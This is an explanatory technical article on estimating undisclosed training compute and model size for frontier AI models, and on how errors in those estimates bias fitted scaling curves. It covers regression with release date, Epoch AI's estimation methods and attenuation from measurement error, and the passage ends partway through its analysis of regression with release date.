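# Fitting and extrapolating AI scaling trends when frontier models' size and training compute are undisclosed

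## The forecasting problem and the missing number

An AI model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and the relation has been regular enough for forecasters to fit a curve to past models and extrapolate it to future ones. This curve, called a scaling curve, relates a measure of capability to the logarithm of training compute. Forecasters use scaling curves to estimate what future models will be able to do, and how much of past progress came from larger training runs and how much from better methods.

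Frontier models are those at or near the highest capability available when they are released, and their developers rarely publish their training compute. Outsiders therefore have decent compute figures for many weaker models, but only guesses, ranges or nothing for the models that matter most to a forecast. Statisticians have long studied regressions with a mismeasured or missing explanatory variable, and much of their work applies here.

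### A developer's own scaling law

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained many language models on one collection of web text. The models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the training data ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read). The researchers measured each model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token of text held out from training. They estimated training compute as about six operations per parameter per training token.

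With model size, data and batch size well matched, loss fell as a power of compute:

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

Here C is compute and C₀ is a constant. Multiplying compute by ten multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, whatever the size of the starting run. Taking logarithms of both sides turns the formula into a straight line with slope −0.05, which is the main reason for plotting compute on a log scale, where equal ratios of compute take up equal distances. A log scale also keeps the runs distinguishable. The relation held across eight orders of magnitude, and on an ordinary axis long enough to include the largest run, nearly all the others would overlap at the left edge.

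The line is this clean because the experimenters chose the model sizes, kept the data and architecture fixed, and knew how much compute each run used. Even so, the constant is specific to their setup. Kaplan and colleagues point out that its value depends on the vocabulary and tokenization, and has no fundamental meaning.

### The curve an outsider fits

Outsiders don't control any training runs, but they can collect a list of released models from many companies, with their scores on public tests, release dates and, where possible, compute. The forum post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* is a small example. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had measured how long humans take on tasks that a given model completes half the time, and had plotted this task length against release date. The post instead plots METR's task lengths against compute estimates from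 the research group Epoch AI, and its title gives the resulting slope. Each compute value in that plot comes from someone else's estimate or disclosure.

Fitting one trend to models from different companies is also difficult. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected 77 openly available models from 21 families, a family being one developer's set of models trained by a common recipe at several sizes. They condensed the benchmark results into a few underlying capability scores, the first of which accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. Within a family, that score rose linearly with log compute, and the linear fit explained more than 90% of the variance. But the slope and height of the line differed between families, because recipes differ in how efficiently they turn compute into capability. A single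 curve through all the families averages over those differences, while fitting each family separately usually leaves only three to five models per fit.

Benchmark scores also need a transformation that loss does not. A score in per cent cannot go below 0 or above 100, while a straight line in log compute will eventually do both. Real scores tend to follow an S-shape: flat while the test is too hard, steep in the middle, flat again once the models have nearly mastered it. The logit straightens this out. For a share p of correct answers it is

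logit(p) = ln( p / (1 − p) )

which is 0 at 50% and grows without limit as p approaches 100%. Its inverse is the sigmoid, the S-shaped curve itself. If each tenfold increase in compute adds one unit of logit, a model that begins at 50% moves to 73%, then 88%, 95% and 98%. The last step is worth three percentage points and the first was worth 23, though the underlying improvement is the same. A forecaster who fitted a straight line to the raw percentages would see a slowdown that came from the test.

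An analyst can either apply the logit to the scores and fit a line, or fit a sigmoid to the raw scores. Ruan and colleagues write the model in the first form, but use the error rate instead of the success rate, which only flips the sign. In practice, the two versions differ near the ends of the scale. The logit is undefined at exactly 0% or 100%, and close to those values one changed answer can move it a lot. On a multiple-choice test with four options, random guessing puts the floor at 25%, so the analyst has to rescale the score before transforming it. A capability index, which estimates a single score from many benchmarks, can have the sigmoid built in, so its scores have no ceiling.

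### The regression

With an index of that kind as the outcome, the outsider's curve is an ordinary linear regression:

capability = a + b × log10(compute) + d × date + residual

The slope b is the number of index points associated with ten times the compute among models of the same date. The coefficient d is the number of points gained per year at the same compute. The constant a sets the zero of the scale, and the residual contains everything else, including benchmark noise and the family differences that Ruan and colleagues found.

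The ratio d/b converts the yearly gain at fixed compute into compute. If a year of better methods adds d points, and a tenfold increase in compute adds b, then the year was worth d/b orders of magnitude of compute. This is the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, and as a multiplier it is 10^(d/b). Rewriting the equation makes the same point:

capability = a + b × [ log10(compute) + (d/b) × date ] + residual

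The term in square brackets is the logarithm of effective compute, meaning compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since a reference date.

An invented example with fixed numbers will make the statistics easier to follow. Suppose that an index gains 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute and 5 points a year at fixed compute, so b = 10 and d = 5. Suppose also that the compute of frontier models grows by 0.65 orders of magnitude a year, about 4.5-fold. Then:

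| Quantity in the invented example | Value |
|---|---|
| b, points per tenfold compute | 10 |
| d, points per year at fixed compute | 5 |
| d/b, yearly efficiency gain | 0.5 orders of magnitude, about 3.2-fold |
| Growth of frontier compute | 0.65 orders of magnitude a year |
| Yearly gain at the frontier, 0.65 × 10 + 5 | 11.5 points |

The index and its two coefficients are made up, but the growth rate is close to the real one. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold, or 0.60 to 0.78 orders of magnitude a year.

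Suppose a forecaster has data only on frontier models, whose compute grew at exactly 0.65 orders of magnitude a year. Log compute is then a linear function of date, so the data determine only the total gain of 11.5 points a year. The true pair, b = 10 and d = 5, fits perfectly, but so does b = 5 and d = 8.25, which implies a yearly efficiency gain of 1.65 orders of magnitude, or about 45-fold. The two pairs give the same forecast as long as compute keeps growing at the same rate. If growth slows to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, the first pair predicts a gain of 8 points a year and the second 9.75. Telling the pairs apart requires models from the same date with very different compute, which in practice means including small models as well as large ones and knowing the compute of both.

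The name "algorithmic efficiency" is also too narrow for d, which includes anything that raises scores over time at fixed compute, such as better training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took one published training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of them with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest budget, the newer data improved results as much as using 12 times the compute would, and the newer recipes as much as using 3.7 times. If the two gains multiply, they come to roughly 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. That is much slower than in the invented example, but the runs were tiny by current standards and covered only pretraining.

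Efficiency gains may depend on model size, because some improvements pay off only in large runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a new architecture saves 10% of compute at 10²⁰ FLOP but is worth four times the compute at 10²⁵. A regression with a single d cannot capture this without an extra term that multiplies date by log compute. An analyst who estimates d mostly from small models, because those have published figures, could therefore underestimate the efficiency gain at the frontier.

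### What developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the most recent systematic count of what AI companies disclose. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, nine of which concern compute, based on each company's flagship model as of May 2025. Only IBM and Writer, a company that sells language models to businesses, disclosed the compute used in the final training run.

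| Developers | Model weights | Size of training data | Compute of final run |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | open | disclosed | disclosed |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta | open | disclosed | not disclosed |
| AI21 Labs | open | not disclosed | not disclosed |
| Writer | closed | disclosed | disclosed |
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI | closed | not disclosed | not disclosed |

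The missing compute figure is a small obstacle for the models of Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta. These are open-weight models, meaning the developer has published the parameters, so anyone can count them. If the number of training tokens is also known, training compute can be estimated at six operations per parameter per token, as Ruan and colleagues did. However, developers of open-weight models don't always disclose the number of training tokens, as with AI21 Labs, and their documentation can be thin. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* notes that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4.

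Both ingredients are missing for the closed models at the frontier. OpenAI and Anthropic scored on none of the nine compute indicators, and Google and xAI scored on one each. Wan and colleagues add that developers are most opaque about compute for the models that Epoch AI estimates used the most. They suspect this is deliberate, since companies that invest heavily in computing capacity may see it as what sets them apart from competitors. Disclosure has also declined in places. AI21 Labs reported 6 × 10²³ FLOP for its 2024 flagship but gave no figure for the next. No company in the index reports how far its training data overlap with the tests used to evaluate its models. This is a problem for the regression too, because a model that has seen the questions scores higher at the same compute and so can inflate d.

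A partial exception came in December 2026, when Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and one of the two lead researchers on the 2020 scaling-law paper, said that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, some of them considerably less, and that outsiders had generally assumed too much. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he accepted that publishing this would put the company at some competitive disadvantage. The forum user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, reports McCandlish's clarification that the figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. Vladimir Nesov replied there that, because McCandlish said only "most", the largest Claude models could still be above 10²⁶ FLOP. On the same day, the other lead researcher on the 2020 paper, Kaplan (2026), published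 Anthropic's pretraining loss over time in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a month after OpenAI had done the same, and remarked that labs rarely share such data.

### The gap at the end of the curve

The missing figures are at the upper end of the curve, so losing them does more harm than random gaps, which would mainly reduce precision. In a least-squares fit, a point's influence on the slope grows with its distance from the average. Suppose the fit uses compute alone and the average model is at 10²⁴ FLOP. A model at 10²⁶ is two orders of magnitude above the average and a model at 10^24.5 is half an order above it, so the same error in capability score moves the slope four times as far for the first model as for the second. Forecasts also start from the upper end. In the invented example, two more years of growth carry the frontier 1.3 orders of magnitude past the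 last data point, and a forecaster who estimated b as 8 instead of 10, with d unchanged, would predict 2.6 points too few.

Wrong compute figures also distort estimates of where progress came from. McCandlish argued that much of the recent gain in capability came from better algorithms, and that compute tracks the advance of the frontier less closely than outsiders expect. Overestimating compute growth would hide part of the contribution from algorithms, as the invented numbers show. If the frontier gains 11.5 points a year, b is 10 and compute grows by 0.65 orders of magnitude a year, then d is 5 and efficiency rises 3.2-fold a year. If compute actually grew by only 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, the same benchmark scores would imply a d of 7.5 and a 5.6-fold annual rise in efficiency.

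How much a forecaster can do about this depends on how much is known about each model's training compute. There may be a figure that is off by some factor, as with open-weight models that have a published token count and, with wider error, closed models that outsiders have estimated. Epoch AI, for example, estimates 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run it knows of. Compute may instead be known only within bounds. A Claude model that falls under McCandlish's statement, for example, has an upper bound of 10²⁶ FLOP and no lower bound. Or compute may be entirely unknown, so that the forecaster has only the model's score and release date.

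## How outsiders estimate training compute and model size

Many of the compute figures that outsiders plot come from Epoch AI's database of notable models. *Estimation*, the database's documentation, describes how Epoch AI's staff arrive at them. If a developer has reported the training compute, the staff copy the number. If not, they calculate it from the chips and the running time, or from the size of the model and the amount of training data. When even those details are scarce, they may estimate it from benchmark scores. Other researchers have tried to estimate the size of closed models from prices or from tests of what a model has memorized. Those methods don't give training compute on their own, because it also depends on the amount of training data.

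### Chips and running time

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

compute = chips × running time × peak speed × utilization

Peak speed is the most operations per second a chip can perform, as listed in the manufacturer's documentation. Utilization is the share of that speed a training run achieves. It is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Epoch AI puts it at 30–50% for large runs.

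Its worked example is ImageGPT, an image-generating model that OpenAI released in 2020. OpenAI's blog post reported that one version took roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning 2,500 days of work for a single Nvidia V100 chip. With 86,400 seconds in a day, the calculation is

2,500 × 86,400 × (125 × 10¹²) × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

OpenAI supplied only the chip-days. Epoch AI assumed the utilization of 0.3 and that OpenAI trained the model with 16-bit numbers, for which the V100 has a peak speed of 125 trillion operations per second. The utilization assumption matters little, since a value of 0.5, the top of the plausible range, would raise the estimate to 1.35 × 10²² FLOP, a factor of 1.7. The number format can matter more, because chips work faster on numbers with fewer bits. MedBERT's developers reported training their medical model for one week on one V100, but not the number format or whether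 they used the chip's special units for matrix multiplication. According to Epoch AI, these missing details could change the estimate by a factor of four.

For a closed frontier model, outsiders also have to guess the number of chips and the training time. Epoch AI based its estimate for GPT-4 on rough values for both, drawn from secondhand reports.

A company's total spending on compute is a poor guide to the compute used in a single training run. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute between July and September 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and runs at 40% utilization, it delivers 7.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. At that rate, $10 billion buys about 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use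 1.4% of that. The rest could go to serving customers, experiments or other models, so an outsider who guesses the split wrongly can easily misestimate the run's compute by a factor of ten.

### Parameters and training tokens

Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has the information, because the count needs no assumption about utilization. For each token, a model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes two FLOP. This is the forward pass, in which the model computes its prediction. In training, a backward pass follows, which works out how to adjust each parameter and costs about twice as much. The total is six:

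compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

If the developer trains on the same data several times, the tokens count each time. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens comes to 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The factor of six is an approximation. Epoch AI also counts operations layer by layer for the original transformer, the 2017 model whose architecture most language models have since adopted. A forward pass takes 3.1 × 10⁸ FLOP per token, and the backward pass takes about twice that. The developers trained on batches of 25,000 tokens for 300,000 steps, so the total is 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The short formula, with the model's 213 million parameters, gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is more than a third too high. Most of the difference comes from about 62 million parameters in tables that convert words into lists of numbers. The model looks these up without multiplying, so they add almost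 no compute. These tables hold a small share of the parameters in large models, so the error is smaller there.

Analysts can make a much bigger mistake with mixture-of-experts models. In these models, many layers consist of parallel blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The formula should include only the active parameters, which are those that process a given token. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, of which an eighth are active, and trains on 20 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but an analyst who used the total parameter count would get 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

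For an open-weight model with a published token count, the result is about as good as a direct disclosure.

### Benchmark scores

When a model's architecture, data and hardware are all undisclosed, Epoch AI can estimate its training compute from its benchmark scores. Using models with known compute, it fits a sigmoid to the scores on each of many benchmarks as a function of log compute. It then finds the compute at which each curve matches the undisclosed model's score. To check the procedure, it withholds some of the scores and sees whether the results remain reasonable. Finally, it combines the estimates with whatever else it knows about the developer's resources.

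The result is the compute that the reference models would have needed to reach the same scores. If the unknown model was trained with better methods, this estimate is too high. In the invented example, an index gains 10 points per tenfold increase in compute and 5 points a year at fixed compute, so a model one year newer than the reference models scores 5 points higher at the same compute. If those 5 points are attributed to extra compute, they equal half an order of magnitude, and the estimate is 3.2 times the true value. The error would be the same for a model from a developer a year ahead of its competitors in efficiency. Epoch AI reduces the problem by choosing similar reference models. For the leading language models of 2024, it used only models about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, or more efficient.

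Noise in benchmark scores also causes larger errors in compute estimates near the top of a benchmark. If each tenfold increase in compute raises the logit of a model's score by one, a model whose true score is 50% but who scores 52% gets a compute estimate 1.2 times too high. For a model with a true score of 97% that scores 99%, the estimate is 13 times too high. Using many benchmarks helps, provided that some are still hard for the model. Because these compute estimates are derived from benchmark scores, Epoch AI advises analysts to leave them out of any study of how scores depend on compute.

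### Epoch AI's confidence classes

Epoch AI assigns its estimates confidence classes, each of which corresponds to a 90% interval. The intervals are symmetrical on a log scale, so an analyst who assumes normally distributed errors on that scale can divide an interval's half-width by 1.645 to get the standard deviation. The "Confident" interval extends 0.5 orders of magnitude to either side, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.30 orders of magnitude.

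| Class | 90% interval | Standard deviation, orders of magnitude | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | ±3× | 0.30 | Directly reported, or only utilization assumed |
| Likely | ±10× | 0.61 | Further details missing, such as the number format |
| Speculative | ±31× | 0.91 | Training time and hardware guessed within credible ranges, as for GPT-4 |

Epoch AI rounds a factor of three up to half an order of magnitude. Without the rounding, the first standard deviation would be 0.29.

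These errors are large compared with the trend that forecasters want to measure. The interval for a speculative figure spans three orders of magnitude. If frontier compute grows by 0.65 orders of magnitude a year, as in the invented example, that equals more than four and a half years of growth.

The classes are also a little awkward to use in a regression, because a single label covers a model's compute, parameters and dataset size, and reflects whichever recorded value is least certain. A model whose developer published its compute could therefore be labelled "Speculative" because Epoch AI had to guess its dataset size. Epoch AI bases the classes on how uncertain the inputs seem, which is sensible when nobody knows the right answers, but the intervals are therefore judgements and may be too narrow or too wide.

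### Prices and speed

Developers of closed models sell access through an API, which lets customers' programs send text to the model and receive its output. The price per token is public, and anyone can measure how fast the output arrives. Both depend on how many parameters the model uses for each token, so outsiders have tried to infer model size from price and speed.

Outsiders can estimate a model's active parameters from its price, because a forward pass takes two FLOP per active parameter for each token. Suppose a developer charges $1 per million tokens and uses the chip from above, which delivers 7.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. If half the price is profit, the other 50 cents pays for 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or 3.6 × 10¹¹ per token. Dividing by two gives 180 billion active parameters. But the same $1 price implies 90 billion if the profit margin is 75%, and 45 billion if utilization is also 20%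 instead of 40%.

A model's observed speed also puts an upper limit on its number of active parameters, because the chips have to read those parameters from memory to produce a token. If a group of chips can read 25 trillion bytes per second, each parameter takes up one byte, and the model writes 100 tokens per second, it can have at most 250 billion active parameters. But outsiders don't know how many chips share the work or how many bytes each parameter takes up. Some providers also use a small model to draft several tokens at a time for the large one to check, in which case this limit doesn't hold.

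*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) puts the uncertainty of such estimates at a factor of two or more. It attributes this to the hardware generation, the serving software, the compression of parameters into fewer bits, and batching, none of which is a property of the model itself. With batching, a chip reads the parameters once and uses them for many customers' requests, so the cost per token falls as more people use the model.

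### Factual recall

Li's alternative is to measure how many obscure facts a model can recall. A model can work out a sum, but it can't work out the year a particular bridge opened, so it has to store that in its parameters. Earlier experiments suggest that language models can store about two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter. A model that can recall more of these facts should therefore have more parameters, however good it is at reasoning.

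The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Li had GPT-5 write most of the easy ones. For the harder tiers he relied mainly on outside databases, since a model can't write questions about facts it hasn't learned. Some of the harder questions require the founding year of a university, museum or sports club. Others require a named computer scientist's field, along with a paper, system, employer or co-author as evidence. Li excluded questions that a model could answer by reasoning.

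Li calibrated the size estimates on 93 open-weight models from 19 developers, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. The share of correct answers rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the parameter count, and the line accounted for 91% of the variance (R² = 0.910). The storage limit alone is a poor guide to any particular model's size. A founding year takes about nine bits, so 1,400 such answers would take less than 13,000 bits, and the smallest model in the study could store thousands of times that much.

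That overstates the precision, because the models span four orders of magnitude, and an error of a factor of three is small next to such a range. The held-out results are more informative. Li removed one model at a time, refitted the line to the others and predicted the missing model's size. The median prediction was off by a factor of 1.48, with 72% of predictions within a factor of two and 86% within a factor of three. Li gives a 90% prediction interval of a factor of about three in either direction, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.29 orders of magnitude. Large misses are more common than in a normal distribution with the same median error, which would put 94% of the models within a factor of three.

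Li also dropped any question that a weaker reference model answered correctly and a stronger one got wrong. This is reasonable because such questions are often ambiguous, but it also removes some evidence against the relation between size and recall, and probably makes the fit look better than it would without the filter.

A calibration of this method on last year's open-weight models should still work reasonably well for this year's closed ones, whereas a curve relating compute to ordinary benchmark scores goes out of date as training methods improve. Among 100 open-weight models with known release dates, Li found almost no tendency for newer ones to know more at a given size. The share of correct answers rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. It would have risen by 1.29 points a month if factual knowledge had become compressible as fast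 as general capability, by one published estimate of that rate.

Li's size estimates are probably too low for models that refuse questions. Developers train many closed models to decline certain questions, for instance about private individuals, and Li counts a refusal as a wrong answer even though the model may well have stored the fact. Li reports that refusals can lower a model's score by tens of percentage points, and therefore treats the estimates for heavily safety-trained models as lower bounds.

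For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predict factual recall better (R² of 0.67) than active parameters do (0.41). A plausible reason is that an expert can store a fact even if most tokens are never routed to it. This makes recall less useful for estimating training compute, because the formula uses active parameters.

### Memorized books

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) also uses memorization as a sign of model size, but tests it with famous texts. Works such as *Alice in Wonderland* appear many times in any large collection of web text, so every model has had many chances to memorize them. Nikolić gives a model passages of various lengths and records how often it predicts the next word correctly. He then subtracts the model's score on obscure texts to separate memorization from general skill at predicting words. The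 subtraction adds noise, so he keeps both the raw and the corrected scores.

This produces hundreds of numbers per model. Nikolić reduces them to one with principal component analysis, a technique that finds the weighted sum on which the models differ most. If z is that sum and N the number of parameters, he fits

ln(N) = B × z + c

to 19 dense open-weight models, meaning models in which every parameter is active for every token. The R² is 0.95. He also compares models in pairs, with a statistical test of whether one of them predicts the texts consistently better. If a closed model beats an open-weight model of known size, it is presumably larger, and the known size becomes a lower bound. This test has a precision and recall of about 90% on the dense models. The final bound for a closed model is the higher of the two results.

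Nikolić presents the results as lower bounds because a model cannot memorize more than its parameters can hold, but may well memorize less. He tested the methods on 16 mixture-of-experts models of known size, and the bound held for all of them. With only 16 cases, the true failure rate could still be as high as 17% at 95% confidence. He then applied the methods to 21 closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba.

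The bounds could still be too high for some closed models. Nikolić assumes that the famous texts are about equally common in all developers' training data, and that size affects memorization more than any other difference between models, such as the length of training. A model would look larger than it is if its developer repeated these texts unusually often or trained it for unusually long. Nikolić also assumes that nobody is trying to defeat the method.

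### From size to compute

An exact parameter count isn't enough to determine training compute, which also depends on the share of parameters that are active and the number of training tokens. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters. If an eighth of them are active and the developer used 40 trillion tokens, the training compute is 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If one in thirty is active and the developer used 10 trillion tokens, it is 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Both combinations are plausible, and the results differ by a factor of 15.

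Errors in a model's estimated total size, active share and token count multiply, so they add on a log scale. If the errors are independent, their variances add. If each estimate has a 90% interval of a factor of three in either direction, its standard deviation is 0.29 in log10 units. The standard deviation of the product is then 0.29 × √3, or 0.50, and its 90% interval is a factor of nearly seven in either direction. This falls between "Confident" and "Likely" by Epoch AI's standards, and a factor of three is optimistic for the active share and token count of a closed model.

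A lower bound on a model's size gives a lower bound on its training compute only when combined with a minimum share of active parameters and a minimum number of training tokens. An outsider has to justify both minimums.

### What counts as training compute

Two people with complete access to a developer's records could still report different figures for training compute, partly because they count operations differently. Hardware often performs a multiplication and an addition as one step. Epoch AI counts that step as two FLOP, so a source that counts it as one will report half as much. Epoch AI also counts an operation on 8-bit numbers the same as one on 16-bit numbers, although chips perform 8-bit operations faster.

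Deciding which operations to include is harder. Epoch AI's total covers pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, as well as the training of any existing model the developer built on. Epoch records fine-tuning, the later training of a finished base model, in a separate column. Its documentation has no specific rules for reinforcement learning, synthetic data or distillation, all of which have become important.

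In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Generating the attempts takes two FLOP per active parameter per token, and learning from them takes more. Applying the usual formula to the pretraining tokens leaves out all of this compute. The omission distorts the growth trend if reinforcement learning's share of compute changes over time. If the share were constant, every model would be off by the same factor. But if it grew from 1% to 50% over several years, pretraining figures would be nearly right for the oldest models and would understate the newest by a factor of two, so recorded compute would grow more slowly than actual compute.

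Synthetic data is training text written by another model. Distillation trains a student model to imitate the output of a teacher model. In both cases, part of the compute that goes into a model is used outside its own training run. For example, a student with 50 billion active parameters might learn from 10 trillion tokens, all written by a teacher with 500 billion active parameters that was itself trained on 20 trillion tokens.

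| Operations included | Total in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Training the student | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| The same, plus writing the 10 trillion tokens | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| The same, plus training the teacher | 7.3 × 10²⁵ |

The largest total is 24 times the smallest, and the best choice depends on the purpose. An estimate of the compute a newcomer would need to build the student from nothing should include the teacher's training. When comparing two students that one company made from the same teacher, it makes more sense to leave the teacher out. A scaling curve needs at least the same choice for every model, but the information needed to apply one consistently is rarely public. For instance, the forum user Vladimir Nesov suspects that Anthropic made Claude Opus 4.8 partly by distilling the larger Mythos 5, but this is an outsider's guess.

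### A check from inside Anthropic

Outsiders almost never learn how accurate their estimates for closed models were. The exception is Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote in an article on 4 December 2026 that public estimates had typically been too high.

If the estimates had merely been imprecise, about as many would have been too low as too high. "Typically too high" suggests an error that many of them share. In symbols, for each model,

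log(estimate) = log(true compute) + shared error + individual error

Averaging over many models reduces their individual errors but not an error they all share. With 25 models in the "Likely" class, individual errors would shift the average by only about 0.12 orders of magnitude. If every estimate were also three times too high, that shared error would raise the average by 0.48 orders of magnitude.

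Outsiders can easily make the same error because they lack the same facts and fill the gaps with similar assumptions. Nesov's estimate of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the Claude Opus 4 models is a good example because he published his reasoning. He revised it the day after Kaplan's article, in the thread backslashN started, and worked out what would have to be different if the true figure were a quarter of his guess.

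| Nesov's assumption about Opus 4 models | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Number format in training | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Computing capacity, in Nvidia H100 chips | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Utilization when serving customers | 0.6–0.7 | about 0.4 |

Both columns are consistent with the formulas above. Training a model with 650 billion parameters on 120 tokens per parameter, at six FLOP per parameter per token, takes 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the revised numbers give 7 × 10²⁵. The hardware method gives about the same reduction, because half as many chips, running at half the speed in the 16-bit format, do a quarter of the work. Both estimates also fit the prices, since a smaller model that is less efficient to serve can cost the same per token. Nesov's original estimate could therefore pass several checks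 that looked independent and still be wrong by a factor of four, because he could adjust one unknown quantity to fit another. The correction also lowered his forecast, from 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the first frontier model of 2027 to 1.5 × 10²⁷ for Anthropic's next large model.

Better training methods would have the same effect. An outsider who assumes ordinary efficiency will conclude that a very capable model took a lot of compute. IT之家 reports that McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, although the company cannot see their figures. If he is right, estimates based on capability would be too high for Claude but might be accurate for other companies' models.

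Different definitions are a less likely explanation. According to McCandlish, the Anthropic figure includes reinforcement learning, which many outside estimates leave out. This omission should have made the outside estimates too low.

Kaplan's remark is a limited test because he gave no figures for individual models, so nobody can calculate the average error, and because it doesn't cover other developers. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 3, from February 2025, as the first model in its data trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and projected from the trend that there would be around 30 such models by the start of 2027. That projection could still come true even if few of the 30 are Claude models.

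Epoch AI's confidence classes describe the uncertainty of each estimate separately. An analyst who fits a curve by converting these classes to standard deviations and treating the errors as independent accounts for random scatter, but not for the possibility that the estimates for all the Claude models are too high while those for the open-weight models are correct.

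## What errors in compute do to the fitted slope

Random errors in compute figures make a fitted scaling curve too flat, even if the figures are right on average. This effect is called attenuation. It happens because the models with the highest recorded compute include a disproportionate number whose compute was overestimated, and these score lower than their recorded compute would suggest. The opposite happens at the low end, so the fitted line flattens. Random errors in capability scores don't have this effect, because they move points up or down and cancel out over many models.

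### Classical error

The simplest case is classical error, which is independent of the true value. Let x be the logarithm of a model's true training compute, w the recorded value and u the error:

w = x + u

Suppose for now that all the models came out on the same date, so that capability depends only on compute and a residual e:

capability = a + b × x + e

The least-squares slope is the covariance of capability with recorded compute, divided by the variance of recorded compute. If u is unrelated to x and e, it adds nothing to the covariance, which remains b × var(x). But u does add to the variance of recorded compute, which becomes var(x) + var(u). With many models, the fitted slope therefore tends to

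b × var(x) / ( var(x) + var(u) )

The fraction multiplying b, called the reliability ratio, is the share of the variance in recorded compute that reflects real differences. Bolfarine and Cordani (1993), in *Estimation of a Structural Linear Regression Model with a Known Reliability Ratio*, cite Wayne Fuller's textbook *Measurement Error Models* (1987) for the term. More data won't correct the fitted slope, because the ratio doesn't depend on the number of models.

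In the invented example, the true slope is 10 index points per tenfold increase in compute. The table shows the fitted slope for each of Epoch AI's three confidence classes, assuming the errors in the compute estimates are classical. The spread is the standard deviation of true log compute, in orders of magnitude. A spread of 1 is plausible for a mixed sample, and 0.5 for frontier models alone.

| Confidence class | Fitted slope, spread of 1 | Fitted slope, spread of 0.5 |
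|---|---|---|
| No error | 10 | 10 |
| Confident | 9.2 | 7.3 |
| Likely | 7.3 | 4.0 |
| Speculative | 5.5 | 2.3 |

The same estimates distort the fitted slope far more in a narrow sample. Restricting the data to frontier models, which are the models a forecast is about, removes much of the true variation in compute but leaves the errors as large as before.

Errors in compute also make the points scatter more widely around the line. Carroll and Ruppert (2002), in a short course based on their textbook *Measurement Error in Nonlinear Models*, show that the residual variance rises by (1 − reliability) × b² × var(x). With "Likely" errors and a spread of 1, the increase is 27 squared index points. If the true standard deviation among models with equal compute is 3 points, the fitted residuals will have a standard deviation of 6. An analyst could easily conclude that compute predicts capability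 poorly, when the extra scatter comes from errors in the compute data.

A reliability ratio from one sample may be badly wrong for another. Carroll and Ruppert compare two nutrition studies, one of Boston-area nurses and one of a national sample, that used the same questionnaire to measure the share of people's energy that came from fat. The error variance was nearly the same in both, but true diets varied more in the national sample. Their figures imply a reliability of about 0.53 for the nurses and 0.74 for the national sample, if errors in repeated answers are independent. Likewise, an analyst who found a reliability of 0.73 for a whole database of AI models couldn't assume the same ratio for its frontier models.

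### Adding release date

Most scaling datasets cover several years, so the regression also needs to include release date. The slope b is then estimated only from differences in compute that release date doesn't explain, but the errors in compute stay the same size.

To see the effect, split true log compute into a trend and a remainder:

x = c + g × date + r

Here c is a constant, g is the yearly growth of log compute in the sample and r is the part that date doesn't explain. The reliability ratio becomes

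reliability = var(r) / ( var(r) + var(u) )

If compute has a trend over time, removing the variance due to that trend lowers the reliability. For example, suppose models are released evenly over three years, and their true compute has a standard deviation of 1 order of magnitude and grows by 0.65 orders of magnitude a year. The trend accounts for about 0.32 of the total variance of 1, leaving 0.68. With "Likely" errors, the reliability falls from 0.73 to 0.65.

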